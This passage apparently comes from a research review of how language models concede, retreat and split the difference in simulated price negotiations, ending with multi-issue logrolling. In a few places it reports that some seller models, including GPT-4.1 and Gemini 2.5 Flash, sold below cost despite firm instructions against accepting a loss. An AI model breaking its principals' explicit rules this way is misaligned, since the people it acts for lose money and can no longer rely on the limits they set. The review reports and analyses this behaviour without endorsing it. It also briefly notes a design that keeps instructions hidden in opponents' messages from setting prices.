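| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.14 | 0.54 | 57.6% | 94.9% | 6.02 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.97 | 0.50 | 49.6% | 92.1% | 5.98 |

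The two most successful sellers had the highest and the lowest concession rates, so a seller's concession rate alone is a poor indicator of its success.

The opening price explains much of this. Suppose each seller has a cost of 100, opens at its average multiple and then concedes at its average rate. o3 would ask 304, then 192, then 141. Gemini 2.5 Pro would ask 206, then 160, then 134. The other three would open between 197 and 214, then ask about 150, then about 124. So o3 could give up more than half of the gap between its price and its cost at each step and still ask more than any other seller. This reconstruction is rough because using averages ignores a lot of variation between games, but it puts o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ahead of the others, as in the actual results.

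The high opening may also have forced the high concession rate. For a second-hand item advertised at $100, Bergemann and colleagues drew the seller's limit between $30 and $45 and the buyer's between $20 and $105. A seller with a limit of $37.50 that opens at 3.04 times that limit asks for $114, which is more than any buyer of that item can pay, so it has to come down a long way to sell. If the same seller opened at about twice its limit, it would ask for $77, which some buyers could accept immediately.

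Bergemann and colleagues describe o3's approach as anchoring high and then conceding to close. The evidence supports the first half of this description much better than the second. o3 opened far above the other models, but its concession rate of 0.55 was almost the same as the 0.54 of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which took a much smaller share.

Buyers show a tidier pattern:

| Buyer | First bid below the asking price by | Concession rate | Surplus share | Deal rate | Average rounds |
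|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 39% | 0.47 | 47.2% | 98.0% | 6.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 0.51 | 44.9% | 96.7% | 7.07 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34% | 0.52 | 35.1% | 94.4% | 6.65 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36% | 0.53 | 34.1% | 94.0% | 6.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37% | 0.67 | 24.3% | 86.4% | 5.72 |

Across the five models, slower concession as a buyer went with more surplus and more closed deals, without exception. This ordering is weaker evidence than it looks, because there are only five models and three of their concession rates fall between 0.51 and 0.53. Still, Gemini 2.5 Flash clearly differed from the rest, conceding two-thirds of its remaining room at a time and coming last on both outcomes.

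It makes sense that a buyer that concedes quickly pays more, but it is less obvious why it also loses more deals, since it reaches acceptable prices sooner. It may have too little left to concede. After two concessions at a rate of 0.67, only about a tenth of the original distance to its limit remains, so if the seller still asks for more, the buyer can barely move and may quit. Bergemann and colleagues associate Flash's results with a cautious style and more walk-aways. They also call its openings unaggressive, but its first bid was in the middle of the five.

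These are all associations, because Bergemann and colleagues didn't assign concession rates to the models. The models also differ in many other ways, including how well they calculate and how readily they leave a negotiation. The rates cover only valid deals and exclude stubborn negotiations that collapsed, so they probably overstate how much the models concede in general. Flash's average as a buyer, for example, leaves out more than 13% of the games in which it could have traded.

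The seller's share also depends on the opponent. As the seller, o3 took 88.4% of the surplus against Gemini 2.5 Flash but 67.7% against another copy of itself. Two copies of DeepSeek-V3 split the surplus almost evenly, 51.5% to 48.5%. The seller's advantage from posting the first price can therefore be small or large, depending on the model in that role.

Bergemann and colleagues interpret o3's selling as price discrimination, in which a seller charges each customer according to what that customer is willing to pay. On this view, the seller starts high and lowers the price gradually to find the buyer's limit. The share o3 took varied between models, which is consistent with this interpretation, but some models may simply resist better than others with the same limit. A more direct test would keep the buyer model and the item the same, change only the buyer's limit, and measure how much the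 price changes.

Some sellers conceded too much in the 200 listings where no price fell within both sides' limits. When o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below cost in 11.5% of these games and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%. o3 never did so when it played both sides. The sellers had firm instructions not to accept a loss, so in some games continued bargaining evidently led them to break a rule that should have ended the negotiation.

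Models also differed in how they handled cheap and expensive goods. As a buyer, o3 kept between 44% and 50% of the surplus whatever its limit, while Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 17% when its limit was in the lowest fifth and 30% when it was in the highest. Bergemann and colleagues see a similarity to the eBay findings. The similarity is limited, because the eBay pattern was explained by the burden of haggling, and the simulator doesn't penalize models for negotiating longer. The researchers suggest instead that expensive items leave a weak buyer more room for error.

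The tournament reports one average rate for each model and role, which isn't enough to draw a concession curve. A model that gave up most of its room in its first step and then held could have the same average as one that held at first and conceded late. The averages do suggest that all five models conceded quickly. Even o3, the firmest buyer, gave up on average nearly half of its remaining room with each new offer.

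### Offers that move backwards

Some models withdraw concessions they have already made, although the curves and rates above assume that a party either moves towards its limit or stands still. Oh and colleagues describe a buyer in AgoraBench that offered $480 for a product, cut its offer to $475 and then $450, and then returned to $480 and closed the deal. They observed such reversals especially in smaller models, such as GPT-4o-mini. They call this behaviour atypical of human bargaining, where offers generally move towards agreement, and argue that it weakens the buyer's position by making its willingness to pay look inconsistent.

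The claim that people rarely take back an offer is plausible and fits the converging offers on eBay, but a general tendency to converge doesn't show how rarely people retract individual offers. A single dialogue also doesn't show how often models do it.

Backward moves also make an average concession rate hard to interpret. Suppose the buyer in this example had a limit of $500. Going from $480 to $475 is a rate of −25%, from $475 to $450 is −100%, and from $450 back to $480 is 60%. The average is about −22%, even though the buyer finished where it began. Counting reversals separately would be much clearer.

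Taking back an offer can be rational, for example if a buyer learns that the product is faulty or finds a better price elsewhere. Winoto, McCalla and Vassileva (2005) proposed a bargaining procedure that allows retreats. According to Nguyen and colleagues, it produced more surplus when the parties were fully rational, but the gains shrank as the parties became less rational. The return to the original price in the AgoraBench example had no such reason behind it.

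Nguyen and colleagues counted backward moves in a larger experiment. GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model, played a freight broker, which pays trucking companies (carriers) to move goods and wants to pay as little as possible. The model negotiated 2,250 times with scripted carriers, for up to ten rounds each. On average, it lowered its bid 2.64 times per negotiation.

The prompt did not forbid moving backwards, although it did advise the model to start low, work upwards and concede gradually. The model also had a legitimate reason to retreat in some games, because Nguyen and colleagues changed the broker's target price once during each negotiation. A related experiment with the same kind of price change suggests that this explains only a small part of the backward moves. In that experiment, brokers that used simple formulas to follow a fixed concession curve moved backwards at most 0.262 times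 per negotiation, about a tenth as often as the model.

Measurement error may contribute to the figure of 2.64. The model wrote its bids in ordinary sentences, and a program that picked out the wrong dollar amount could record a retreat that never happened. But it would take many such errors to produce the whole figure.

### Curves imposed by a program

The simplest way to stop a model from retreating is not to let it set prices. In Nguyen and colleagues' system, a formula computes every bid, and the language model, if there is one, only puts it into words. The formula doesn't take the carrier's messages as input, so instructions hidden in them can't change the price.

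The broker starts from a minimum price and moves up a Faratin curve towards a target. Nguyen and colleagues set the curve's shape parameter, *e*, to 3 divided by the gap between the two prices, measured as a percentage of the minimum. With a gap of 1%, *e* is 3, and the broker concedes early because there is little to gain from holding out. With a gap of 7.5%, *e* is 0.4, and the broker concedes little until late.

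A problem arises if the target changes in the middle of a negotiation, because the new curve can fall below what the broker has already offered. For example, with a minimum of $1,000 and a target of $1,020, *e* is 1.5 and the broker bids $1,012.60 in round 5 of 10. The company's pricing system then lowers the target to $1,014, which raises *e* to about 2.1, and the new curve gives $1,011.03 in round 6.

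To avoid this, the program finds the point on the new curve that matches its last bid. Here that point is just before round 8, so the program jumps to round 8 and bids $1,012.62, then $1,013.33 and $1,014. Its bids also can't fall when the new target is below its last bid. If the new target had been only $1,010, the broker would have stayed at $1,012.60 unless the target changed again.

Nguyen and colleagues compared this design with fixed curves in 21,000 simulated negotiations per strategy. The opponents were five types of scripted carrier, from cooperative to very stubborn. Savings measure how far the agreed price was below the broker's maximum, as a fraction of the range between its minimum and maximum:

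| Broker's rule | Deal rate | Savings when a deal was reached | Backward moves per negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed curve, *e* = 0.6 | 66.0% | 0.722 | 0.074 |
| Fixed curve, *e* = 1 | 68.4% | 0.691 | 0.165 |
| Fixed curve, *e* = 2 | 72.3% | 0.636 | 0.262 |
| Adaptive curve, no retreats | 65.1% | 0.690 | 0 |

The adaptive design never moved backwards, as intended, but it saved less than the fixed curves. If a lost deal counts as zero savings, it averaged 0.449 over all negotiations, while the fixed curves averaged between 0.460 and 0.477. The ban on retreats may explain a little of this gap, because the broker had to freeze its bid in 3.2% of negotiations and only 29.7% of those ended in a deal. A company might accept the loss to avoid a reputation for bad faith, but the simulation doesn't put a value on reputation.

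The three fixed curves also help interpret Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, because the experimenters assigned each broker's pace. Brokers that conceded earlier closed more deals and saved less on each one. In the tournament, the buyer that conceded fastest, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also got worse prices, but it closed fewer deals. Fast concessions alone are therefore unlikely to explain its lost deals. Its readiness to quit, or something else about how it negotiates, probably played a part.

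In a smaller comparison, GPT-OSS 20B did about as well setting its own prices as the adaptive formula did. The model reached agreement in 69.6% of negotiations and the formula in 64.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model also saved less per deal (0.642 against 0.690). Its advantage in agreement rate came from the hardliner carrier, with which it closed 32.9% of negotiations, compared with 4.4% for the formula. Despite its retreats, the model went higher when the carrier would not move.

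Buyers that follow a fixed concession schedule can close far fewer deals than buyers that choose their own prices. *Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs* (Xia, He and colleagues, 2024) introduced OG-Narrator, in which a program raises the buyer's bid linearly from 50% to 100% of its budget while a model writes the messages. Oh and colleagues tested it with six newer models as buyers, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, against a DeepSeek-V3.2 seller. In the single-product markets, buyers closed 36.2% of negotiations with the schedule and 96.4% when they chose their own prices. The seller tended to leave before the bids had risen far enough. When Gemini 1.5 Pro was the seller, it continued negotiating for longer, but the negotiations ended in an impasse.

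Yet two of the six buyers scored better with the schedule. Oh and colleagues' overall measure combines the buyer's share of the surplus, how far the price fell from the seller's opening price, and whether the buyer got the product it wanted. A failed negotiation scores zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 1.457 to 1.856 on this measure, and Gemini 3 Flash from 1.870 to 2.116. Both lost deals, but better results in the deals they made more than made up for it. These two models seem to have offered too much when they chose their own prices.

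Describing a concession curve in a model's prompt controls its offers less tightly than scripting them. Nguyen and colleagues replaced their scripted carriers with GPT-OSS 20B and told it to play the same five characters, with set limits on how much to concede per round. The scripted hardliner almost never reached a deal, but the model playing that role did in 52.9% of negotiations, and the broker got better prices from it than from the script. But when the model played a carrier that waits for the deadline, it closed 71.6% of negotiations, while the script closed all of them.

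### Whether models match the other side's concessions

When people haggle, a concession from one side often seems to prompt one from the other. If models also reciprocate, a party could get more from them by making generous early concessions, but otherwise it would lose money by doing so.

Concessions that shrink together are poor evidence that the two sides are matching each other. For example, a seller might open at 70 with a limit of 40, and a buyer at 42 with a limit of 60, with each giving up a fifth of its remaining room per round regardless of what the other does. The seller comes down by 6, 4.8 and 3.84, and the buyer goes up by 3.6, 2.88 and 2.30. The buyer's step is 60% of the seller's each time, which an observer could easily mistake for reciprocity.

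The tit-for-tat negotiators in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments don't settle the question, because they were instructed to mirror their opponents, but the experiments do show that matching can stall a negotiation. One scripted broker copied the size of the carrier's last concession, with an occasional extra step to break a deadlock. Against carriers that opened very high and then barely moved, it reached a deal only 6.5% of the time, because each side was waiting for the other to concede. A broker using the adaptive curve reached one 25.2% of the time.

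When GPT-OSS 20B played a tit-for-tat carrier, it reached agreement about as often as the scripted version (91.7% against 93.3%), but sooner and at prices better for the broker. It may have answered the broker's concessions with larger ones. It also opened a little lower than the prompt specified, which would also lower the price.

A model can also treat a concession as information about the other side. In one AgoraBench negotiation, Oh and colleagues prompted a Gemini 1.5 Pro buyer to estimate the seller's cost as the negotiation progressed. After the seller made a sizeable concession, the buyer reasoned that the cost was probably closer to $400 and considered what a deal at $450 would be worth. This reasoning gives the buyer a reason to hold out for a lower price instead of conceding in return.

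A scripted opponent like the one in TERMS-Bench would allow a proper test of whether models reciprocate concessions. The script could randomly make a large or small concession from the same position, and the researcher would compare the model's next move. Suppose a buyer has bid 42 against an asking price of 70. The seller drops to 60 in half of the games and to 66 in the other half. A buyer that reciprocates should raise its bid more after the drop to 60.

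A buyer that splits the difference between the two latest offers would raise its bid less when the seller concedes more. It would go up by 9, from 42 to 51, if the seller drops to 60, but by 12, from 42 to 54, if the seller drops only to 66. The same experiment could therefore show whether a buyer reciprocates concessions or splits the difference.

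## Whether models meet in the middle

Negotiators who split the difference may be settling at the midpoint of their latest offers, their opening offers or their private limits. If the limits are 40 and 60 and the opening offers are 58 and 42, both pairs have a midpoint of 50.

If the seller instead opens at 70, the midpoint of the openings rises to 56, while the midpoint of the limits stays at 50. If the two settle at 56, the seller gets 6 more by asking for 12 more, and its share of the surplus rises from 50% to 80%, although neither side has changed its mind about what the object is worth. A habit of meeting halfway is therefore enough to make high openings profitable, and it would look just like anchoring in a correlation between opening and final prices.

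Once someone makes a third offer, the latest two offers are no longer the two openings. If the seller opens at 70, the buyer answers with 42, and each side in turn then proposes the midpoint of the latest two offers, the next offers are 56, 49, 52.5 and so on, approaching about 51.3. Keniston, Larsen and colleagues (2021) prove in *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining* that such a sequence always approaches one-third of the first offer plus two-thirds of the second, so the side that answers has twice as much influence as the side that opens. Raising the seller's opening from 58 to 70 would add 4 to the eventual price, compared with 6 if the buyer had accepted the first midpoint.

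### What people split

Keniston and colleagues collected complete sequences of offers from seven settings. For every offer from the third onwards, they calculated how far the negotiator had moved from their own last price towards the other side's. A seller who asked for $200, heard a bid of $160 and now asks for $180 has moved halfway.

| Setting | Offers that were exact splits | Higher chance of acceptance for a split |
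|---|---|---|
| Auto-rickshaw rides in India | 19% | 6 points (not significant) |
| Used cars sold between businesses | 18% | 12 points |
| International tariffs | 17% | 7 points |
| Street bargaining on a Spanish game show | 14% | 15 points |
| eBay | 12% | 8 points |
| Houses in Colorado | 8% | 16 points (not significant) |
| Insurance claims for injuries | 4% | 22 points |

Exact splits were a minority of offers in all seven settings, but they were more common than nearby fractions in each. The last column compares splits with other offers after adjusting for how generous each offer was. In most settings, people were more likely to accept a split than an offer that was slightly better for them. The tariff figures are less comparable because the researchers treated zero and the existing tariff as the first two offers.

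When people split the difference, they mainly split the latest two offers. In the used-car data, 18.2% of offers fell halfway between the latest two, while 5.0% fell halfway between an earlier pair. On eBay the figures were 11.8% and 4.4%. This comparison makes it less likely that people were just choosing round numbers, since the midpoints of earlier offers should be round about as often. Some of the datasets include private information, such as a car seller's secret reserve price, but it had less to do with where people split than the latest two offers did.

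A split of this kind rarely divides the real gains evenly. If the seller's limit is 40, the buyer's is 60, and their latest offers are 58 and 52, the midpoint of 55 gives the seller 75% of the gains. Keniston and colleagues suggest that the split still seems fair because each side's refusal supports a claim about what the item is worth to them. Suppose a buyer turns down $100 and offers $50, which the seller also turns down. The buyer can claim that the item is worth no more than $100 to them, because otherwise they might have accepted. The seller can likewise claim to need at least $50. Both can then treat $50 to $100 as the range to divide, and $75 divides it equally.

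The midpoint is easy to calculate, but this simpler explanation doesn't account for why the other side is so willing to accept it, or why an offer to split the difference from one side made the same offer from the other more likely in four of the six settings where the researchers could check. The published version, *Splitting the Difference in Incomplete-Information Bargaining* (2024), adds that the other side is less likely to walk away after an even split. Backus and colleagues had already reported in *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* that eBay traders prefer to make and accept such offers, and that existing theories of bargaining don't explain this preference.

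The human convention of splitting the difference therefore applies to prices that both sides can see. It gives reason to expect a deal halfway between the private limits only if the offers happen to be evenly placed around those limits. Experiments with models have mostly compared the closing price with the midpoint of the limits, which doesn't directly test whether models split the difference between offers.

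### An early result close to the midpoint

In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra haggle over an item, with the seller making the first offer. They used ten costs for the seller and ten values for the buyer, from $1,000 to $1,900, and ran ten conversations for each of the 100 combinations. Neither side knew the other's limit. When a profitable deal was possible, the models reached one about 92% of the time.

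Deng and colleagues define the fair price as the midpoint between the buyer's and seller's limits. They measure the agreed price's distance from it as a fraction of the zone of possible agreement. This fraction equals the seller's share of the surplus minus one half. The average was about 8.7%, which would give the seller roughly 59% of the surplus. They concluded that neither side could take much advantage of the other.

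Individual deals can be far from the midpoint even when their average is near it. Deng and colleagues print two successful conversations in which the seller's limit is $1,000 and the buyer's is $1,100. The buyer pays $1,100 in one, which gives the seller the whole surplus, and $1,000 in the other, which gives the buyer all of it. The average price is $1,050, the midpoint between the limits.

The researchers also ran games in which both models knew both limits and could have calculated the midpoint, but prices did not settle there. The seller took about 63% of the surplus when the prompts described both sides as patient, and about 78% when the prompts described them as busy and willing to settle for a slightly worse price. When only the buyer knew both limits and both sides were impatient, the split was about even.

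Deng and colleagues explain the seller's advantage with Ariel Rubinstein's theory of bargaining between fully informed parties. Each side has a discount factor, the fraction of a gain's value that remains if the deal comes one round later. Two perfectly patient parties split the surplus evenly, but if they are equally impatient, whoever makes the first offer gets more, because refusing it would delay the other side's gain by a round. When both have the discount factor δ, the side that offers first gets 1/(1 + δ) of the surplus. A 78% share implies a δ of about 0.28, and a 63% share implies about 0.59.

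However, the prompts didn't include a discount factor, and this formula gives one for any seller's share between 50% and 100%. The better evidence for the theory is that the seller's share stayed fairly steady as the buyer's value rose from $2,000 to $2,900. The model is now several generations old, and Deng and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept rather than an assessment of any particular model.

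### Models and people selling the same house

Shah and colleagues compared the self-play prices of four small OpenAI models with human ones in Heddaya and colleagues' house sale, where the limits are $225,000 and $235,000. The median prices, in thousands of dollars, were:

| Negotiators | Conversation | Numbers only | Buyer's surplus share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 230.0 | 230.0 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 228.5 | 228.0 | 65–70% |
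| o4-mini | 226.3 | 226.0 | 87–90% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 225.0 | 225.0 | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 225.0 | 225.0 | 100% |

People settled at the midpoint between the two sides' limits, but none of the models did. Shah and colleagues take this as a sign that people balance both sides' interests while models aim for a fixed point.

But people had several other reasons to arrive at $230,000. Heddaya and colleagues told buyers to get as close as possible to $220,000 and sellers to get as close as possible to $240,000, and the midpoint of those aims is also $230,000. It is a round number too. The instructions also imply a market value of about $230,000. Both sides saw the prices and floor areas of three similar houses nearby, and multiplying each one's price per square foot by the 1,846 square feet of the house for sale gives about $229,600, $230,000 and $230,400. In one printed excerpt, a buyer argues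 from this kind of comparison.

People did not all settle at the median price of $230,000. For one analysis, Heddaya and colleagues excluded the spoken negotiations that had failed or had closed at exactly that price, which left 119 of 178. About 173 had ended in a deal, so roughly 54 of those deals, or 31%, must have closed at exactly $230,000. The rest closed above or below it, so people's prices varied more than the median suggests.

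The low prices between models may owe a lot to their instructions. Shah and colleagues print the prompts for a later part of the study, which give the buyer a target price of $225,000, the same as the seller's limit. A buyer that bids $225,000 under that prompt has bid its own target, rather than working out the seller's limit or failing to think about it. For the main experiment, the researchers say only that they used prompts similar to the human ones. If those prompts also set a target of $225,000, the model buyers had a different goal from the human buyers, who were aiming for $220,000.

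The buyer's target price still doesn't explain why the seller agreed to it. With GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, the seller typically accepted the lowest price it was allowed to take for a house advertised at $240,000. Shah and colleagues describe these results partly as a weakness of the buyers, which they say failed to assert value, but a buyer that paid the seller's minimum got the lowest price possible.

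Shah and colleagues also conclude that the ability to negotiate doesn't improve with better models, but self-play prices can't establish that. Any price between the limits creates the same total gain of $10,000, and whatever one copy of the model loses, the other wins. A price of $225,000 shows that one copy did much better than the other, but not that the model is a worse negotiator than one that settles at $228,500.

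People and models also used different tactics, which the researchers labelled with the help of GPT-4.1. Active listening and sympathetic questions made up 30% of the human strategies but less than 5% of every model's. o4-mini invented an alternative offer in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for people.

### Fitting a curve to a handful of offers

Shah and colleagues wanted to measure how the two sides reached these prices as well as the prices themselves. The standard concession curve bends in only one direction, so it can't describe a negotiator who holds firm, then gives ground quickly, then holds firm again. They replaced it with an S-shaped curve based on the hyperbolic tangent, a function that rises from −1 to 1:

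offer in turn *x* = *d* + *b* × tanh(*ax* − *c*)

The curve runs between *d* − *b* and *d* + *b*. *a* sets how quickly it crosses from one end to the other, and *c* shifts the crossing earlier or later. For a buyer that starts near $226,000 and ends near $234,000, *d* would be 230 and *b* would be 4, in thousands of dollars. The researchers fitted one curve to each side of each negotiation and took the median values for each model.

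They call *d* the anchor and report it as the side's first offer, but in their own equation it is the centre of the curve. When people negotiated in conversation, the anchor was $230,500 for buyers and $229,500 for sellers. If these were first offers, buyers would have started by bidding $1,000 more than sellers were asking. Heddaya and colleagues' records of the same negotiations include early bids as low as $170,000 and early asking prices as high as $270,000, so people's offers converged around $230,000 rather than starting there.

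In numbers-only games, GPT-4.1-mini had the highest seller's anchor of the four models, at $228,000, yet Shah and colleagues say that this seller revealed its limit early. If its offers followed a full S-curve centred on $228,000 and ended at $225,000, they began at about $231,000. The model would then have opened at a reasonable price and conceded its whole margin, which is a different weakness from opening too low.

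Burstiness, one of two further measures of pace, is meant to capture the fastest rate of concession, which on this curve is *a* times *b*. The researchers rescale *a* and *b* to run from 0 to 1 across all the fitted negotiations before multiplying them. As a result, a burstiness of 0.5 can't be converted into dollars per turn, and it could change if another model were added to the study.

The Concession-Rigidity Index measures how much of the negotiation falls outside the stretch of rapid concessions. For *T* turns, it is:

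rigidity = 1 − 1.32 / (|*a*| × *T*)

In a five-turn negotiation with an *a* of 1, the rapid stretch lasts 1.32 turns and the index is 0.74. If *a* is 0.2, the stretch would last 6.6 turns, longer than the negotiation, and the index would be −0.32, even though Shah and colleagues say it always lies between 0 and 1. The constant 1.32 is also doubtful, because their equation for the ends of the rapid stretch gives 1.76. Elsewhere they describe the index differently, as the fraction of turns in which a side refuses to concede or repeats an offer.

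This last description is the intuitive meaning of rigidity, but the index can misrepresent it badly. GPT-4.1-mini's buyer's anchor and median price were both $225,000, so its typical buyer appears to have hardly moved. Yet its rigidity in conversation was 0.008, the lowest of all, and Shah and colleagues suggest that it was over-compliant. When every offer is the same, *b* is zero and the curve is flat for any *a*. The index depends on *a*, so it is arbitrary for a buyer that never moves.

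Even when offers do move, there are very few of them, because the negotiations lasted only about five or six turns on average. If a turn is one side's offer, each side made only two or three offers, and infinitely many curves with four adjustable values can pass exactly through three points. If each turn contains an offer from both sides, each curve has five or six points, which is still too few to tell whether its shape is right. It is unclear why Shah and colleagues report 5.1 turns for numbers-only negotiations between people when Heddaya and colleagues counted 29.2 in the dataset those negotiations come from.

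The reported prices are also somewhat doubtful, because a sale has a single price but Shah and colleagues report different spreads of deal prices for buyers and sellers of the same model. The median prices for buyers and sellers match, so the broad finding that these models settled below $230,000 probably stands. The burstiness and rigidity figures are much weaker evidence about how people and models pace their concessions.

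### Giving one side a stronger position

If models met in the middle, their price would stay the same even when one side had good alternatives and plenty of time. Shah and colleagues rewrote the prompts to create six such situations, keeping the limits at $225,000 and $235,000. The strong seller's house is in high demand, while the weak seller needs to sell during a recession. The strong buyer is an investor with several similar houses to choose from. The weak buyer has young children, a spouse who wants to move and no other house in view.

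These are the median prices in thousands of dollars when the prompt also described the house and the nearby sales:

| Situation | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong seller | 235.0 | 232.5 | 225.0 | 226.3 |
| Weak seller | 235.0 | 232.5 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Strong buyer | 235.0 | 230.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Weak buyer | 235.0 | 233.8 | 225.0 | 233.8 |
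| Both strong | 233.8 | 230.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| Both weak | 235.0 | 233.8 | 225.0 | 225.0 |

GPT-4o-mini always sold at the seller's limit, and GPT-4.1-nano nearly always sold at the buyer's limit. o4-mini sometimes reacted in the wrong direction. For example, its desperate seller got $235,000, while its seller with a sought-after house got $226,300.

GPT-4.1-mini responded consistently to the buyer's bargaining power, although Shah and colleagues conclude that the models ignored bargaining power or responded to it inconsistently. Its price was $230,000 whenever the buyer was strong, $232,500 when the prompt gave the buyer no particular strength or weakness, and $233,800 whenever the buyer was weak. These differences are in the expected direction. The seller's position did not affect the price.

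The price of $232,500 may itself result from splitting the difference, since it is exactly halfway between the buyer's target of $225,000 and the asking price of $240,000. Two models that started from those prices and met in the middle would end up there, but anyone comparing the result with the midpoint of the limits would count it as a failure to compromise. Only the individual offers could show whether this happened.

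GPT-4.1-mini's pattern disappeared when the researchers removed the description of the house and the nearby sales. The model then sold the house for $225,000 in all six situations, as did o4-mini. GPT-4o-mini did the same in five of the six, and only GPT-4.1-nano still closed above $230,000. Information about the market evidently had a large effect on the price, possibly because sellers could use it to justify asking for more.

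It is harder to say how large the reaction to bargaining power should have been. A good alternative normally improves a party's limit, but here the limits didn't change, and the prompts described the alternatives without putting a price on them. The human data also can't show whether people would have adapted to these six situations, though the paper says that people, unlike models, adapt smoothly. Those data come from a single version of the house sale in which neither side had a special advantage.

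### Widening the gap between the limits

The self-play games of Ríos and colleagues, which used zones of different widths, are a better test of whether models split the surplus between the limits. If models met halfway between the limits, the buyer and seller would gain equally at every width. But they gained equally only at the width where the advantage passed from seller to buyer, about 50 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 65 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

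This is good evidence against a norm based on the limits, which is unsurprising given that neither side knew the other's. It is still compatible with splitting the difference between offers. Suppose a seller with a limit of 40 opens at 80 out of habit, the buyer answers 50, and they meet at 65. The seller gains 25. If only the buyer's limit changes, the results are:

| Buyer's limit | Width of the zone | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
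|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| 90 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 130 | 90 | 25 | 65 |

The advantage shifts from seller to buyer at a width of 50, as it did for Claude, even though this pair always splits the difference between its offers. By the same reasoning, Gemini's later crossover would correspond to a seller that gains about 32.5.

This explanation depends on which limit the researchers moved, and they don't specify that. If they widened the zone by lowering the seller's limit, a fixed price would give the opposite result, with the buyer ahead in narrow zones and the seller ahead in wide ones. In practice, though, the offers probably changed somewhat with the limits. The crossover points are also approximate, because there were only 20 games at each width.

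The experiment also shows that testing a single width can mislead. A researcher who tested only a width of 50 would have found that Claude divides the surplus equally and might have credited it with a sense of fairness. The human result in the house sale has the same limitation, because the zone was always $10,000 wide. Averaging over many widths can also mislead, because the seller's gains in some games can cancel the buyer's gains in others. Such canceling could explain DeepSeek-V3's nearly even split in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, where o3 playing itself gave the seller about two-thirds.

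### Looking for splits in the offers

None of these results shows whether models share the human habit of splitting the difference between the latest two offers. Deng, Shah, Ríos and their colleagues report prices, gains or fitted curves, while the evidence for the habit in humans comes from counting individual offers.

Deng and colleagues print four complete conversations, which include 11 offers made after both sides had named a price. None falls exactly halfway between the latest two prices. The closest came from a seller that dropped from $1,400 to $1,200 against a bid of $1,050, when the midpoint was $1,225. At the human rates of 4% to 19%, a sample this small could easily contain no splits, so it can't show whether models differ from people.

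In the transcript from *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, a buyer that had bid $25 answered a suggestion of $35 with $30, the midpoint. But $30 is also a round number, and Ríos and colleagues found that models favour multiples of five in their opening offers. We therefore can't tell from these prices whether the buyer was splitting the difference or choosing a round number.

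Researchers could better identify which midpoint a model is aiming for by choosing limits and opening offers with different midpoints. If a seller with a limit of 40 opens at 57 and a buyer with a limit of 66 answers 44, the midpoint of the offers is 50.5 and the midpoint of the limits is 53. A seller that next asks for 50.5 is very probably splitting the offers, while one that asks for 50 may just be favoring round numbers. The two sides could then exchange a few more prices before the next test, so that the midpoint of the latest offers also differs from that of the opening offers. Researchers could also script one side to offer some models an exact split and others a slightly better price, then compare how often the models accept each. People often prefer the split, but a model that only maximizes its own gain should accept the better price at least as often.

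## Concessions when several issues are on the table

When price is the only issue, every dollar one side gives up goes to the other. With several issues, meeting in the middle on each one can leave both sides worse off than another deal they could have made.

### Why halving every issue wastes value

Suppose a supplier and a shop have to agree on a payment date and a delivery date. The supplier is short of cash, so getting its way is worth 80 points to it on payment and 20 on delivery. The shop has empty shelves, so it values delivery at 80 and payment at 20. A halfway outcome on an issue gives each side half the points it assigns to that issue.

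| Agreement | Supplier | Shop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway on both issues | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Supplier wins payment, shop wins delivery | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Supplier wins both | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Starting from the compromise in the first row, the supplier could give up its remaining 10 points on delivery and gain 40 on payment, while the shop gave up 10 on payment and gained 40 on delivery. Logrolling is this kind of exchange, in which each side gives way on an issue it cares less about in return for one that matters more to it. An agreement is Pareto-efficient if no other agreement would make one side better off without hurting the other. The compromise isn't Pareto-efficient, because the trade makes both sides better off. The trade is Pareto-efficient, but so is the lopsided deal in the last row, so an efficient agreement isn't necessarily fair.

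If both sides valued payment at 80, there would be nothing to trade, and every division of the two issues would total 100. An experiment can therefore detect missed trades only if the two sides have different priorities. The hiring negotiation in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), for example, includes issues that the two sides prioritize differently, issues on which they want the same thing, and issues on which they are simply opposed.

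Splitting the difference between the latest offers, as people often do when haggling over a price, can produce the wasteful compromise. If the supplier and the shop both open by demanding everything, the midpoint of their offers is halfway on both issues.

### How often people miss the trade

People often settle for the compromise. In *The Mythical Fixed Pie*, Bazerman (2003) blames the assumption that anything good for the other side is bad for one's own. Executives who miss a trade in his simulated negotiations tell him they didn't know one was possible. *Social perception in negotiation* likewise attributes suboptimal compromises mainly to mistaken beliefs about what the other side wants.

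People can even miss outcomes that both sides prefer. *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making* (Thompson and Hrebec, 1996) reviewed 32 experiments in which pairs with compatible interests settled on something worse for both, sometimes after realising that their interests were compatible. In an eight-issue simulation that Bazerman describes, the two sides wanted the same outcome on two issues, yet 39% of pairs failed to agree on that outcome for at least one of them.

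The 39% figure covers issues on which both sides want the same thing, so nobody has to give anything up. Logrolling is different because it requires finding two issues and conceding on one. In HC Leadership Essentials' *3 Workplace Negotiation Myths Debunked*, Leigh Thompson estimates that managers in her simulations miss about 20% of potential mutual gains. The estimate comes from a publisher's blog and depends on the exercises she used. Taken at face value, it suggests that managers find a good part of the available trades. Halving both issues in the example above would lose 60 of 160 points, or 37.5%.

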